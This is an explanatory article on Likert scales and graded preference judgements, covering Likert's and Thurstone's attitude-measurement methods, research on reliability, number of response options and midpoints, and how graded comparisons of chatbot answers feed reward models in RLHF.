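# Likert Scales and Graded Preference Judgements, from Attitude Surveys to AI Training Data

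## What a graded judgement records

A graded judgement is an answer chosen from a series of ordered steps. A passenger who answers yes or no when asked whether a new bus timetable is an improvement gives only the direction of their opinion. If the form offers five boxes from "much worse" to "much better", the passenger can also report how much better or worse they think the timetable is. Psychologists and pollsters have collected answers of this kind since Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist, published an attitude scale in 1932, and such scales are now common in customer surveys and medical questionnaires. More recently, developers of AI chatbots have adopted the format, paying people to compare two answers from a model and mark which is better, often in several degrees. They then train the model on these ratings.

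Survey researchers call a single question or statement an item, and they call the ordered categories for answering it response options. On a dentist's feedback form, "The staff explained the treatment clearly" is an item, and the boxes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are its response options.

### One judgement, three records

Suppose a person asks a chatbot why some bread dough has failed to rise, and gets two answers, A and B. Both give old yeast and a cold kitchen as the causes. A also includes a way to test the yeast in warm water, while B digresses into the history of sourdough. The person finds A somewhat better, and this judgement can be recorded in at least three ways.

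One kind of judgement is a binary choice, which records only which of two things is better. For example, an optician asks whether the letters look sharper through one lens or the other. For the bread answers, the record is the letter A.

Another is a pair of ratings. A rating is a grade for one thing by itself, as when a guest gives a hotel four stars without comparing it with others. On a scale from 1 to 5, the person might give A a 4 and B a 3.

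A graded comparison records which of two things a person judges better and by how much, in ordered categories. An optician's patient makes one by answering "a lot sharper with the first" when comparing two lenses. On an eight-point scale where 1 means "A much better" and 8 means "B much better", positions 1 to 4 favour A and positions 5 to 8 favour B, with stronger preferences towards the ends and no neutral position. A mark of 3 therefore records a preference for A that is weaker than a 1 or 2 but stronger than a 4.

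The differences between these records become clear when the same person judges other pairs of answers. The numbers below are invented, but a sensible person could give all of them.

| What the person thinks | Binary choice | Ratings of A and B (1 to 5) | Graded comparison (1 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are good, A somewhat better | A | 4 and 3 | 3 |
| Both are bad, A somewhat less bad | A | 2 and 1 | 3 |
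| Both are good, A better by a hair | A | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| A is excellent, B is useless | A | 5 and 1 | 1 |

A binary choice of A shows which answer the rater preferred, but not whether A won narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether it was a good answer or only the less bad of two. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, Lambert points out that the winning answer in preference data is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative.

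A graded comparison records how much better one answer seems than the other, so it distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one. The person judges only the difference between A and B, not how good either is, so two good answers and two bad ones can both produce a 3. The rating also doesn't measure how sure the person is, because someone can be quite certain that A is only slightly better.

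Ratings preserve the level of quality but tend to lose small differences, since two answers can easily fall into the same category even when one is slightly better than the other.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers from a small language model, and separately collected comparisons of the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. Across 500 pairs with human judges, the two ratings were equal 40.8 per cent of the time, and the direct comparison was a tie 30.9 per cent of the time. In about two thirds of the pairs with equal ratings, judges picked a winner in the direct comparison. The ratings and comparisons matched in only 40.6 per cent of pairs overall, but most of the mismatches were a tie in one and a winner in the other. They had opposite winners in 14.2 per cent of pairs.

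Some of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons is surely ordinary noise rather than an effect of coarse categories, because people also disagree with one another when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others and found 62.7 per cent agreement, counting a case as half an agreement when only one side had said "equal". (An annotator is a person, or an AI model, that judges outputs for training data.)

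A second weakness of ratings is that people use the numbers differently, so one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3. In the same study, the human annotators gave the top grade of 7 freely, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that graded the same answers, gave it less than 5 per cent of the time. A strict judge and a lenient one can still agree that answer A is better than answer B, so comparisons do not require a shared standard the way ratings do.

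Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, because the same experts both rated and compared the same material. Fifteen specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, five specialists to each of three categories, on qualities such as brush technique and composition. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs, choosing one or declaring a tie. For each method, the researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings agreed, using a statistic (Kendall's *W*) that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings.

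The comparisons took far more work, since each expert made 612 of them for each quality but only 50 ratings. But Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage held when they equalised the number of judgements. The comparisons ranked the landscapes on a scale with arbitrary units, so they could not show whether the best one was good or only better than the others. To determine that, the researchers returned to the ratings and used the paintings whose grades the experts had largely agreed on as fixed points. Two statistical methods for converting the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 then gave results that differed by an average of 0.157 points, compared with 0.282 without the fixed points.

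The format can change the judgement as well as the record of it, so the discussion so far has simplified by treating the judgement as complete before the researcher chooses a notation. In one case that Bansal and colleagues examined, annotators who compared two answers preferred the more detailed one, while those who rated the answers singly marked it down heavily, partly for being so dense. A person who sees two answers side by side may notice and care about different things from a person who sees only one.

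### Order and distance

If A is rated 4 and B is rated 3, whether it is meaningful to say that A is better by one depends on what type of data the ratings are.

Ordinal data have categories with an order but no known distances between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up a minute ahead of the next runner. In interval data, equal differences between the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example, since the rise from 10 to 15 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 25.

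The distinction in this form comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by which changes to their numbers would leave them as good as before. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. His example was the hardness of minerals, and a hardness scale would rank minerals just as well if its first three grades were numbered 1, 5 and 40 instead of 1, 2 and 3. An interval scale allows only multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit or dates from one calendar to another. Any other change that preserves the order would make equal steps unequal. The zero on an interval scale is a convention, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10.

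In the bread example, the two good answers were rated 4 and 3 and the two bad ones 2 and 1, so the answers in each pair were one point apart. If the five categories were renumbered 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, the order, which is all that ordinal data records, would stay the same. But the good answers would now be four points apart and the bad ones still one. The ratings alone cannot show which numbering is closer to what the person felt. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), a paper on how researchers judge computer-generated text, acknowledges that careful wording can steer people towards treating the steps as equal, but says there is no guarantee that they will interpret the distances as intended.

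A graded comparison avoids the subtraction because the person judges the gap directly. But its eight positions are also ordered categories, so the step from 3 to 2 may represent a smaller change in opinion than the step from 2 to 1.

### Two things called a Likert scale

Both the ratings and the eight-point comparison often go by the name "Likert scale". Strictly, neither is one.

In the strict sense, a Likert scale is a summed score over many items. To measure attitudes to public transport, a researcher might write twenty statements about buses and trains, have people respond to each in the same ordered categories, number the categories, and add up each person's numbers to get the measurement. Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues (2025), in *Likert Scales*, a practical guide for researchers, state that "a single item within a Likert scale is not a Likert scale", and that its response format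 isn't one either. They prefer "Likert-type item" for the single statement and "Likert response format" for the row of options.

In the loose sense, which researchers often use, a Likert scale is any single question with ordered response options. *Four Years in Review* (2020), which examined papers on how people interact with robots, found that 29 per cent of them called a single item a Likert scale, and that another 14 per cent described their questionnaires in too little detail to tell. The review says this misuse may not affect a paper's conclusions, but could lead readers to think the result is more reliable than it is. That concern is reasonable, because odd wording in one statement has only a small effect on a total over twenty statements but affects the whole measurement when there is only one.

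AI researchers mostly follow the loose usage. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of methods for evaluating generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, making them the most common rating method. In this field, "Likert scale" commonly means rating one piece of text with a single whole number, from 1 to 5 or a similar range. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* uses the term this way and gives the strict definition only in a footnote.

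AI researchers also use the word "Likert" for comparisons, not just ratings. Lambert describes a "Likert scale" between two responses as the most common technique for collecting preferences, and gives a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version without one. A 4 on a five-point rating means that an answer is good, while a 4 on Lambert's five-point comparison means that B is better than A, though both may be bad. Anyone who opens a file of "five-point Likert data" therefore needs to check first whether each number rates one answer or compares two.

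### What AI developers do with the judgements

The main use of such comparisons in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. Developers therefore show people pairs of outputs, collect many thousands of their judgements, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each response a single score, and developers adjust it until the responses people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. They usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The language model then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and developers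 train the language model towards high scores. The reward model takes the place of human judges because they could never read everything the language model writes during training.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential case. The AI company Anthropic gathered about 160,000 comparisons from paid workers, who chatted with a model and at each turn chose between two responses and could mark how strongly they preferred one. The researchers used that mark to discard the comparisons with the weakest preference, then treated every remaining comparison as a binary choice of equal weight. Under this procedure, they would have recorded the person's 3 on the eight-point scale for the bread answers as a plain A, the same as a 1, and discarded a 4.

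## How Likert turned many answers into one score

Rensis Likert (1903–1981) came from Cheyenne, Wyoming, studied civil engineering and then sociology at the University of Michigan, and earned a doctorate in psychology at Columbia University in 1932. He later ran opinion surveys for the US government and directed the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research until 1970.

Likert introduced the scale in his doctoral thesis, *A technique for the measurement of attitudes* (1932). He wanted to give each person a single number for how far they leaned for or against something, such as cooperation between nations. He found the leading method, developed by the University of Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, "exceedingly laborious".

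Simpler methods already existed, but they had a poor reputation. Katz and Allport, in *Students' Attitudes* (1931), describe a survey on war that offered students five options for each of 150 statements, from "certainly right" to "certainly wrong". Other researchers had added up yes-or-no answers, as in a set of twenty questions that sorted students at Dartmouth and Yale into radicals and conservatives. Katz and Allport objected that adding answers up weights every question equally before anyone has checked that each one reflects the attitude. They also criticised a scale of seven degrees of closeness to other nationalities, because its inventor had averaged the step numbers without any guarantee that the steps were equal. Likert's contribution was to test whether a crude sum of graded answers did worse than a careful method.

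### Thurstone's judges

Thurstone's method starts by finding out how favourable each statement is. For *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929), Thurstone and Chave collected 130 statements about the church, ranging from high praise to contempt, and printed each on a slip of paper. They asked people to sort the slips into eleven piles, with A for the highest appreciation of the church, F for neutral statements and K for the strongest depreciation. The other eight piles had only letters, because descriptions would have fixed the spacing in advance, and Thurstone and Chave wanted the sorters to space the piles so that each step felt like an equal shift of opinion.

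These sorters judged the statements rather than giving their own opinions. According to the instructions, the work would take each sorter about 45 minutes. The final table covers 300 sorters, so at that rate one scale on one topic would have taken about 225 hours of sorting.

The researchers gave each statement a scale value based on the piles in which the judges had put it. They could then pick a couple of dozen statements spread evenly along the scale and give them to the people whose attitudes they wanted to measure. Each person marked the statements they agreed with, and their score was the median scale value of those statements. Someone who agreed with statements valued at 2.1, 3.0 and 4.4 would score 3.0.

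Likert's second complaint was that the method assumes judges sort the statements in the same way whatever they think of the topic. The psychologist Hinckley tested this in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale*, using 114 statements about Black Americans. The three groups of judges were white students friendly to Black people, white students who thought Black people inferior, and educated Black people. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* (1931), reported that the three groups produced practically identical scales. That answers much of the complaint, though screening the judges could hide some disagreement. In the church study, Thurstone and Chave excluded as careless any judge who put 30 or more statements in one pile. Some of those judges may have had views so strong that most of the statements really did look alike to them.

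### The sigma method

Likert avoided using judges by asking people for their own opinions and working out the numbers from their answers. More than 2,000 undergraduates at nine colleges and universities filled in the questionnaire, and Likert analysed the answers of 650. The items covered attitudes to internationalism, imperialism and Black Americans. Some offered three response options and others five, such as "strongly approve", "approve", "undecided", "disapprove" and "strongly disapprove".

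To add up a person's answers, Likert first needed a number for each option. He calculated it from the share of students who chose that option, using what he called the sigma method, after the Greek letter for the standard deviation. The method assumes that the attitude behind an item follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most people near the average and few at the extremes. The students who chose the lowest option make up the bottom slice of the curve, those who chose the next option make up the slice above it, and so on. The boundary between two slices is a threshold, the point on the attitude scale where people switch from one option to the next. Everyone in a slice gets the same number, which is the average position of the people in that slice, measured in standard deviations from the average of the whole group.

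On statement 16 of the survey, the shares for the five options were 13, 43, 21, 13 and 10 per cent. The average position within a slice that runs from *a* to *b* on a standard normal curve is

(φ(*a*) − φ(*b*)) / *p*

where φ is the height of the curve at a point and *p* is the share of people in the slice. For the second option, *p* is 0.43. The slice starts where the lowest 13 per cent of students end, at −1.126, and stops where the lowest 56 per cent end, at +0.151. The curve has a height of 0.2115 at the lower threshold and 0.3944 at the upper one. Subtracting gives −0.1829, and dividing by 0.43 gives −0.43. The same calculation for the other options produces the rest of this table.

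| Option, from low to high | Share of students | Sigma value | Distance from the option below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | −1.63 | |
| 2 | 43% | −0.43 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 21% | +0.43 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 13% | +0.99 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 10% | +1.76 | 0.77 |

The distances between options are very unequal. Moving from option 1 to option 2 counts for more than twice as much as moving from option 3 to option 4. The middle option also doesn't score zero, because this method sets zero at the group's average and more than half of these students chose an option below the middle.

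The numbers therefore depend on who answered. If Likert had put statement 16 to army officers or trade unionists, the share of people choosing each answer would probably have been different, and so would the value given to that answer. *Opinion-Attitude Methodology*, a later review of the field, points out that most attitude studies used college students or whoever else was available, and that their conclusions hold only for the population sampled.

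Likert said openly that the bell curve was an assumption. He thought the distribution of answers made it reasonable for an experiment, but he acknowledged its dangers and hoped later work would either justify it or make it unnecessary.

### Scoring from 1 to 5

Likert's next step made it largely unnecessary. He ignored the shares and numbered the options of every five-option item from 1 to 5. High numbers had to represent the same end of the attitude throughout, such as the most internationalist, so he reversed the numbering for statements worded the other way. On a scale where high totals meant a favourable attitude towards Black Americans, for example, strong agreement with an insult to them scored 1 and strong disagreement scored 5. A person's score was the sum of the numbers for their answers.

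Likert scored the same questionnaires with the elaborate calculation and by counting from 1 to 5, and the totals had a correlation of about 0.99. (A correlation of 1 means that a straight line converts one set of scores exactly into the other, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.) The two methods put people in almost the same order, at almost the same relative distances.

The uneven steps in the table have little effect on the scores. Even on statement 16 alone, the sigma values and the whole numbers have a correlation of about 0.99 across the students, because both rise from option to option and the unevenness is small compared with the difference between the low and high options.

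Adding items together can reduce the unevenness further, because different statements have their long steps in different places. Suppose another statement had the shares of statement 16 in reverse, with 10 per cent of students on the lowest option and 13 per cent on the highest. Its longest step would be at the top instead of the bottom. A person who moved up one option on both statements would gain 1.97, 1.42, 1.42 or 1.97, depending on where they started. The longest step on the pair is about 1.4 times the shortest, compared with 2.1 times for statement 16 alone. Over twenty or more statements with various shares, much of the remaining unevenness averages out, unless the answers are all lopsided in the same way, for instance because nearly everyone approved of every statement.

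Likert, Roslow and Murphy got a similar result in *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales* (1934) when they gave some statements more weight than others. They based the points for each answer on the values that Thurstone's judges had given the statements. For a statement about the Chinese with a value of 7.8, a person received 7.8 points for strong agreement, 6.65 for agreement, 5.5 for a question mark, 4.35 for disagreement and 3.2 for strong disagreement. Each step between answers was 1.15 points, but it would be 2.25 for a more extreme statement with a value of 10, so agreement with an extreme statement moved the total more than agreement with a mild one. The totals were still very close to those from plain 1-to-5 scoring, and Likert and colleagues concluded that the extra effort was unwarranted.

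### Reliability

Two scoring methods can agree and both be poor, so Likert also needed to know how reliable the totals were. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree under equivalent conditions. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 64 and 77 kilograms for the same person within a minute is unreliable.

People remember their answers when they are asked the same questions twice, so researchers of the time often gave them two equivalent sets of items, or split one set in half, and correlated the two scores. Each half has fewer items than the full set, so the correlation between halves understates the full set's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the full set is 2*r* / (1 + *r*). In *An Experimental Comparison of Statistical and Case History Methods of Attitude Research*, which used a Thurstone scale,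 the two forms had a correlation of 0.88, so the formula gives 0.94 for both together. The result of splitting a set depends partly on how the researcher divides the items. Revelle and Condon's modern tutorial *Reliability from α to ω* therefore distinguishes measures for the worst, average and best possible splits. The commonly used coefficient alpha measures reliability for the average split.

Likert compared his scoring with Thurstone's on a scale of attitudes to war that D. D. Droba had built using Thurstone's method. Students marked the statements they agreed with, as Thurstone required, and also graded every statement on five options. Likert found that 1-to-5 scoring needed only about half as many items to be as reliable as Thurstone's. Ferguson's *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* (1941) gives the reliabilities for the war scale as about 0.88 with Likert's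 scoring and 0.76 with Thurstone's. These figures are consistent with Likert's finding, since by the Spearman–Brown formula a scale with a reliability of 0.76 would have to be about 2.3 times as long to reach 0.88.

Likert and colleagues repeated the comparison in 1934 on ten Thurstone scales, with thirteen groups of male students, one from a high school and the rest from colleges in New York. After they adjusted for the number of items, the simple scoring was more reliable on every scale and in every group. The two methods also ranked people similarly, so the gain in reliability didn't come from measuring something else.

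Ferguson thought the gain was unsurprising, since adding steps to a scale was well known to increase reliability, up to a limit. His explanation seems right, because Thurstone's score uses only the statements a person agrees with and treats lukewarm and passionate agreement alike, while Likert's uses a graded answer to every statement. But this hardly counts against Likert's method, since it means the method gets more information from the same questionnaire.

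Ferguson's more serious criticism was that judges had already sorted the statements in the war scale by Thurstone's method. The comparison therefore showed that a researcher could score a scale without the judges' values, but not that a researcher could build an equally good scale without judges. Likert had built a scale of internationalism without them, but its correlation with the war scale was only 0.67, and Ferguson noted that the two might measure different things.

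To test the point, Ferguson took a survey other researchers had built by Likert's method and asked 100 people to rate how favourable an attitude each statement expressed. On four of the five scales in the analysis, nearly all the statements were either very favourable or very unfavourable. Thurstone's scoring requires an even spread, so it could not be used on those four. On the fifth scale, about economic conservatism, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.70. Ferguson concluded that Likert's technique did not remove the need for judges.

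The experiment shows that the two methods select different statements and that their scores are not always interchangeable, but it doesn't show that Likert's scales are worse. Thurstone's method needs neutral statements so that a neutral person has something to agree with, but on a Likert scale that person can choose the middle option on a favourable statement.

### Which statements belong in the sum

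Without judges, a researcher needs another way to find bad statements. Likert checked for internal consistency, which means that scores on the statements rise and fall together. As Likert and colleagues describe it, the researcher adds up each person's scores, takes roughly the top and bottom quarters, and compares how the two groups answered each statement. The high group should score higher on every statement. If the two groups score about the same on one, it doesn't separate people and should be dropped. If the high group scores lower, the researcher has probably numbered the options backwards.

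This check can catch an irrelevant statement among many relevant ones, but it can't show what the statements have in common. Answers to twenty items about internationalism might correlate because they all reflect how much foreign news a person reads. So neither this check nor a high reliability settles Katz and Allport's question of whether the summed items represent the attitude well.

Some statements failed before any analysis because nobody could say which answer should score 5. One item on the war scale read: "Compulsory military training in all countries should be reduced but not eliminated." A pacifist may disagree because they want the training eliminated, and a militarist because they don't want it reduced, yet both would get the same score. Such an item is called double-barrelled because it covers two things but allows only one answer.

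Most of the statements that Likert and colleagues had to drop were near the middle of Thurstone's scale. Thurstone and Chave also advised against double-barrelled statements, but allowed them as neutral statements when nothing better was available. Their scoring can make some use of a moderate statement, because agreeing with it puts a person near the middle. Likert's scoring works only when stronger agreement always indicates a position closer to the same end of the scale.

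### What the total can support

Even a reliable total only summarises what people say, and Likert cautioned that verbal answers are an uncertain guide to conduct. Thurstone and Chave had taken the same position. They defined an opinion as the verbal expression of an attitude, and accepted that people may shade their opinions out of courtesy or fear. They did not think watching behaviour would solve the problem, since a politician may be hospitable to someone they dislike and tell the truth only to a close friend. Their scale measured the attitude a person expressed, and they did not claim to predict what the person would do.

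The statistical results also apply only to sums of answers, which is a narrower reach than the popularity of five-option questions suggests. If a total over twenty items has a reliability of 0.88, the figure for the war scale, running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives a reliability of about 0.27 for a typical single item. A researcher therefore learns little about a person's attitude to war from one such answer. This doesn't mean that people answer each item almost at random, because the calculation counts as error everything in an answer that the other items don't share, including a person's steady dislike of one particular word.

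The correlation of 0.99 between the two scoring methods doesn't show that the steps from 1 to 5 are equal, because unequal steps can also produce a high correlation. If the options on statement 16 had the numbers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, these would still have a correlation of about 0.96 with the numbers 1 to 5. Researchers still dispute whether to treat the steps as equal. Likert's experiments give good reason to trust a sum of many graded answers that passes the check for internal consistency, but they don't show that a person who ticks "approve" on one item has an attitude of 4.

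## The response options: number, symmetry and midpoint

In his experiments, Likert tested how to score the response options but largely took the options themselves as given. A researcher writing a new question has to decide how many options to offer, whether to include a midpoint and how to label them.

### How many options

The number of options limits how much information an answer can carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among *K* options carries at most log₂ *K* bits, which is 1 bit for two options, 2.3 for five and 3 for eight. Going from two options to three raises the limit by 0.58 bits, but going from seven to eight raises it by only 0.19.

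An answer carries the maximum of 2.3 bits only if people choose all the options equally often and make no errors. In Likert's survey, 43 per cent of the students who answered statement 16 chose one option and only 10 per cent chose another. If *p* is the share choosing each option, the information is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the options, which gives 2.1 bits for that statement.

Errors can remove much more information. Suppose people use eight options equally often but can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, 5 from 6 or 7 from 8, and pick at random within each pair. Each answer then carries 2 bits of information about their opinion, the same as if they had chosen equally often among four options without error. The number of options worth offering therefore depends on how finely people can grade their own opinions, and researchers have run many experiments to find out.

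Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, rate a shop or restaurant on five aspects of its service. Each person answered the same five questions eleven times, once on each scale from 2 to 11 options and once by writing down a number from 0 to 100. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings so the researchers could correlate the two sets of scores.

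*How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) tested 3,434 Taiwanese pupils with an average age of 13.7. The pupils answered ten questions on each of six types of career interest, using scales that ranged from five options to a slider. Different classes used different formats, with some overlap.

| Number of options | Preston and Colman: correlation between first and second test | Preston and Colman: coefficient alpha | Yang and colleagues: reliability, averaged over six interests |
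|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 20 | | | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Slider | | | 0.88 |

In both experiments, most of the gain came by about seven options. Yang and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the results for 5 to 20 options and found that the slope changed at 7.6. The same 371 pupils used the scales with five, seven and nine options, so the early rise doesn't come from comparing different children. In the Leicester experiment, the differences in alpha could have been due to chance, but the correlation between the two tests was significantly lower with 101 options than with eight or nine.

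In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), the psychologist Leonard Simms and his colleagues put the limit slightly lower. They randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to complete a personality questionnaire with between 2 and 11 options or with a slider. Scores were less precise with two to five options, and going beyond six brought no improvement. A review of health questionnaires, *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, cites an analysis that favoured four to six options, because with more than six, the analysts typically had to merge some to make their statistical model fit.

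Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between questions and people. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* describes an influential review by Cox, who argued that more options let people express finer differences but add random error when people can't use the finer steps. Cox thought no single number suited every case, though two or three options were too few and more than nine brought no benefit. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, scales with six and eleven options were more reliable when people had chosen the number of options themselves.

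Higher reliability doesn't always mean better measurement, because habits such as favouring the extremes can make people's answers consistent regardless of what they think about the topic. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, a study of job satisfaction questions, cites earlier work in which such habits accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers with six options than with four.

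If extra options improved measurement, scores should also correlate better with what they ought to predict. Simms and colleagues found that these correlations didn't follow the same pattern as precision. *The Agony of Choice* (Egloff, Müssig and Kubiak, 2021) also found that the number of options had no effect on validity among 540 people. This is only weak evidence against extra options, because the expected improvement is tiny. Because of random error, the observed correlation is proportional to the square root of the scores' reliability, so raising reliability from 0.82 to 0.85 would raise a correlation of 0.300 to about 0.305, a difference too small for an experiment with a few hundred people to detect.

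Items with more options take slightly longer to answer. Egloff and colleagues found that people needed 1.7 seconds more per item with eleven options than with two, or 102 seconds over 60 items. Their participants found two options, eleven options and a slider less acceptable than the questionnaire's original format. Preston and Colman asked people to rate each format from 0 to 100 for how well it let them express their feelings. Two options scored 18, five scored 64 and ten scored 76, though the two-option format scored best of the three for speed.

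A researcher can also gain reliability by asking more questions. Yang and colleagues simulated questionnaires of different lengths and found a reliability of 0.81 for 11 items with three options each, in a sample of 200. Tripling the options to nine raised it to 0.85, but roughly doubling the items, to 21, raised it to 0.90. With 61 items it was 0.97 even with three options, and a continuous scale added only 0.01. The simulated people never had trouble telling neighbouring options apart, so the benefit of extra options is probably smaller in practice. The number of options matters more when someone wants to learn as much as possible from one judgement than in a long questionnaire, because there are no other items to add information.

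### Symmetric and unbalanced scales

A symmetric scale has as many options on one side of neutral as on the other, worded as mirror images. "Very poor, fairly poor, neither poor nor good, fairly good, very good" is symmetric. Leaving out "fairly poor" makes the scale unbalanced and can raise the average rating even if respondents' opinions stay the same.

Suppose 100 passengers rate a bus service on the symmetric scale. Ten choose "very poor", 30 "fairly poor", 20 the middle option, 30 "fairly good" and 10 "very good". If the company scores the options from −2 to +2, the average is 0. Without "fairly poor", the 30 mildly unhappy passengers have to choose another option. If 24 choose the middle option and six choose "very poor", the average rises to +0.18, and the share of negative answers falls from 40 to 16 per cent.

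An unbalanced scale can still be useful. If nearly all passengers are satisfied, several grades of satisfaction will distinguish between them better than several grades of dissatisfaction that few would choose. But the company can't then treat the middle of the scale as neutral, or compare the average score with one from a symmetric scale.

A symmetric scale needs matching wording as well as equal numbers of options on each side. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, a study of how the British public uses middle options, one question about nanotechnology offered "very important", "fairly important", "neither important nor unimportant", "not very important" and "not at all important". The middle option suggests that importance has an opposite, as approval has disapproval, but "not at all important" means the absence of importance. The question mixes what survey researchers call a bipolar scale,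 which has two opposing sides, with a unipolar scale, which runs from none of something to a lot of it.

A question's wording can also be balanced, meaning that it names both sides, as in "Do you favour or oppose the plan?" This seems to matter less, at least online. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* (2016) found very similar answers to all three kinds of question.

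Response options with symmetrical wording don't necessarily cover equal ranges of attitude. By Likert's sigma method, which assumes that attitudes follow a bell curve, the second option on statement 16 covered 1.28 standard deviations of the attitude scale, while the fourth, its counterpart on the other side, covered only 0.54. But if the students' attitudes were lopsided, equal ranges could have produced the same shares of answers. The answers to one question aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

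### What a middle answer means

The midpoint is the neutral central option, and only a scale with an odd number of options can have one. Likert's midpoint was "undecided". The usual wording is now "neutral" or "neither agree nor disagree", according to the ATD, an association for workplace trainers.

Midpoint labels such as "neutral" and "undecided" don't mean the same thing, and respondents also choose them for other reasons. Suppose a survey includes the statement "The new bus timetable is an improvement." One passenger sees equal gains and losses, and is neutral. Another hasn't made up their mind. A third thinks it is better on weekdays and worse on Sundays, so their answer is "it depends". A fourth never takes the bus, and a fifth works for the bus company and would rather not say. If all five tick the middle box, each scores 3 out of 5, but only the first clearly belongs halfway between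 approval and disapproval.

*Middle alternatives revisited* tested how often people choose the midpoint because they have no opinion, using face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain in 2008. Interviewers asked each person one of three questions, about the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Anyone who chose the "neither" option then had to say whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or didn't really have one.

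Only 16 per cent of those who had chosen "neither" on the European Commission said their opinion was in the middle. The figures were 13 per cent for nanotechnology and 25 per cent for modified food. Once the researchers had also sorted the answers of people who rejected both explanations and gave their own, between 69 and 84 per cent of the middle answers meant no opinion. This cut the share of the public counted as neutral on the European Commission from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

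Adding a "don't know" option to the card did not fix this. In a second survey, it raised the share of people answering "don't know" about the European Commission by 7 percentage points, but those people would otherwise have taken a side, and the share choosing "neither" stayed the same. The researchers think people choose "neither" to avoid admitting ignorance. Consistent with this, people who chose "neither" despite having no opinion were more interested in politics or science than those who said "don't know" at once, though on nanotechnology the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

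The researchers deliberately picked obscure topics, so these percentages are probably near the high end. People answering questions about their own personality almost certainly know something about the subject. Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, found that the midpoint mostly worked as intended on personality questionnaires, in that the people who chose it fell between those who agreed and those who disagreed. It was less informative on questions about honesty and treating others well, where some people may have chosen it to avoid an embarrassing answer.

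### Odd or even

An even number of options leaves no midpoint, so everyone has to lean one way. Simms favours this. In an interview for *Strongly agree*, a university news article (Gambini, 2019), he says that people who don't know, don't care or want to finish quickly pick the middle number, which "adds noise, not signal". His experiment gives the argument some support, since six options did better than five. But six options also allow one more grade, so the improvement may have nothing to do with removing the midpoint.

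The main objection to omitting the midpoint is that people without a preference must invent one. Suppose 36 people out of 100 favour a plan, 24 oppose it and 40 say they have no preference. Among those with a view, 60 per cent are in favour. If the other 40 have to choose and split evenly, the result is 56 to 44, and the majority looks weaker than it is. If a large majority of them agree out of politeness, it looks stronger. But if the 40 have slight preferences and would choose a midpoint only to save effort, forcing a choice reveals those preferences.

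Kankaraš and Capecchi studied how people who choose the midpoint respond when it isn't offered. They gave 1,606 Americans personality questions twice, in random order, once with five options and once without the middle one, "neither agree nor disagree". More than 90 per cent of the midpoint answers changed to plain "agree" or "disagree", and the rest to "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

If people had chosen at random among the four remaining options, only half of the answers would have gone to the two mild ones. So most people who chose the midpoint weren't hiding strong views. But someone with no opinion would probably choose a mild answer too, so the result can't separate neutrality from ignorance. The moved answers also leaned the same way as everyone else's. On self-efficacy, where most people rated themselves highly, those who had chosen the midpoint tended to move towards the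 high end. Some may have leaned slightly that way all along, while others may have guessed at the more flattering answer.

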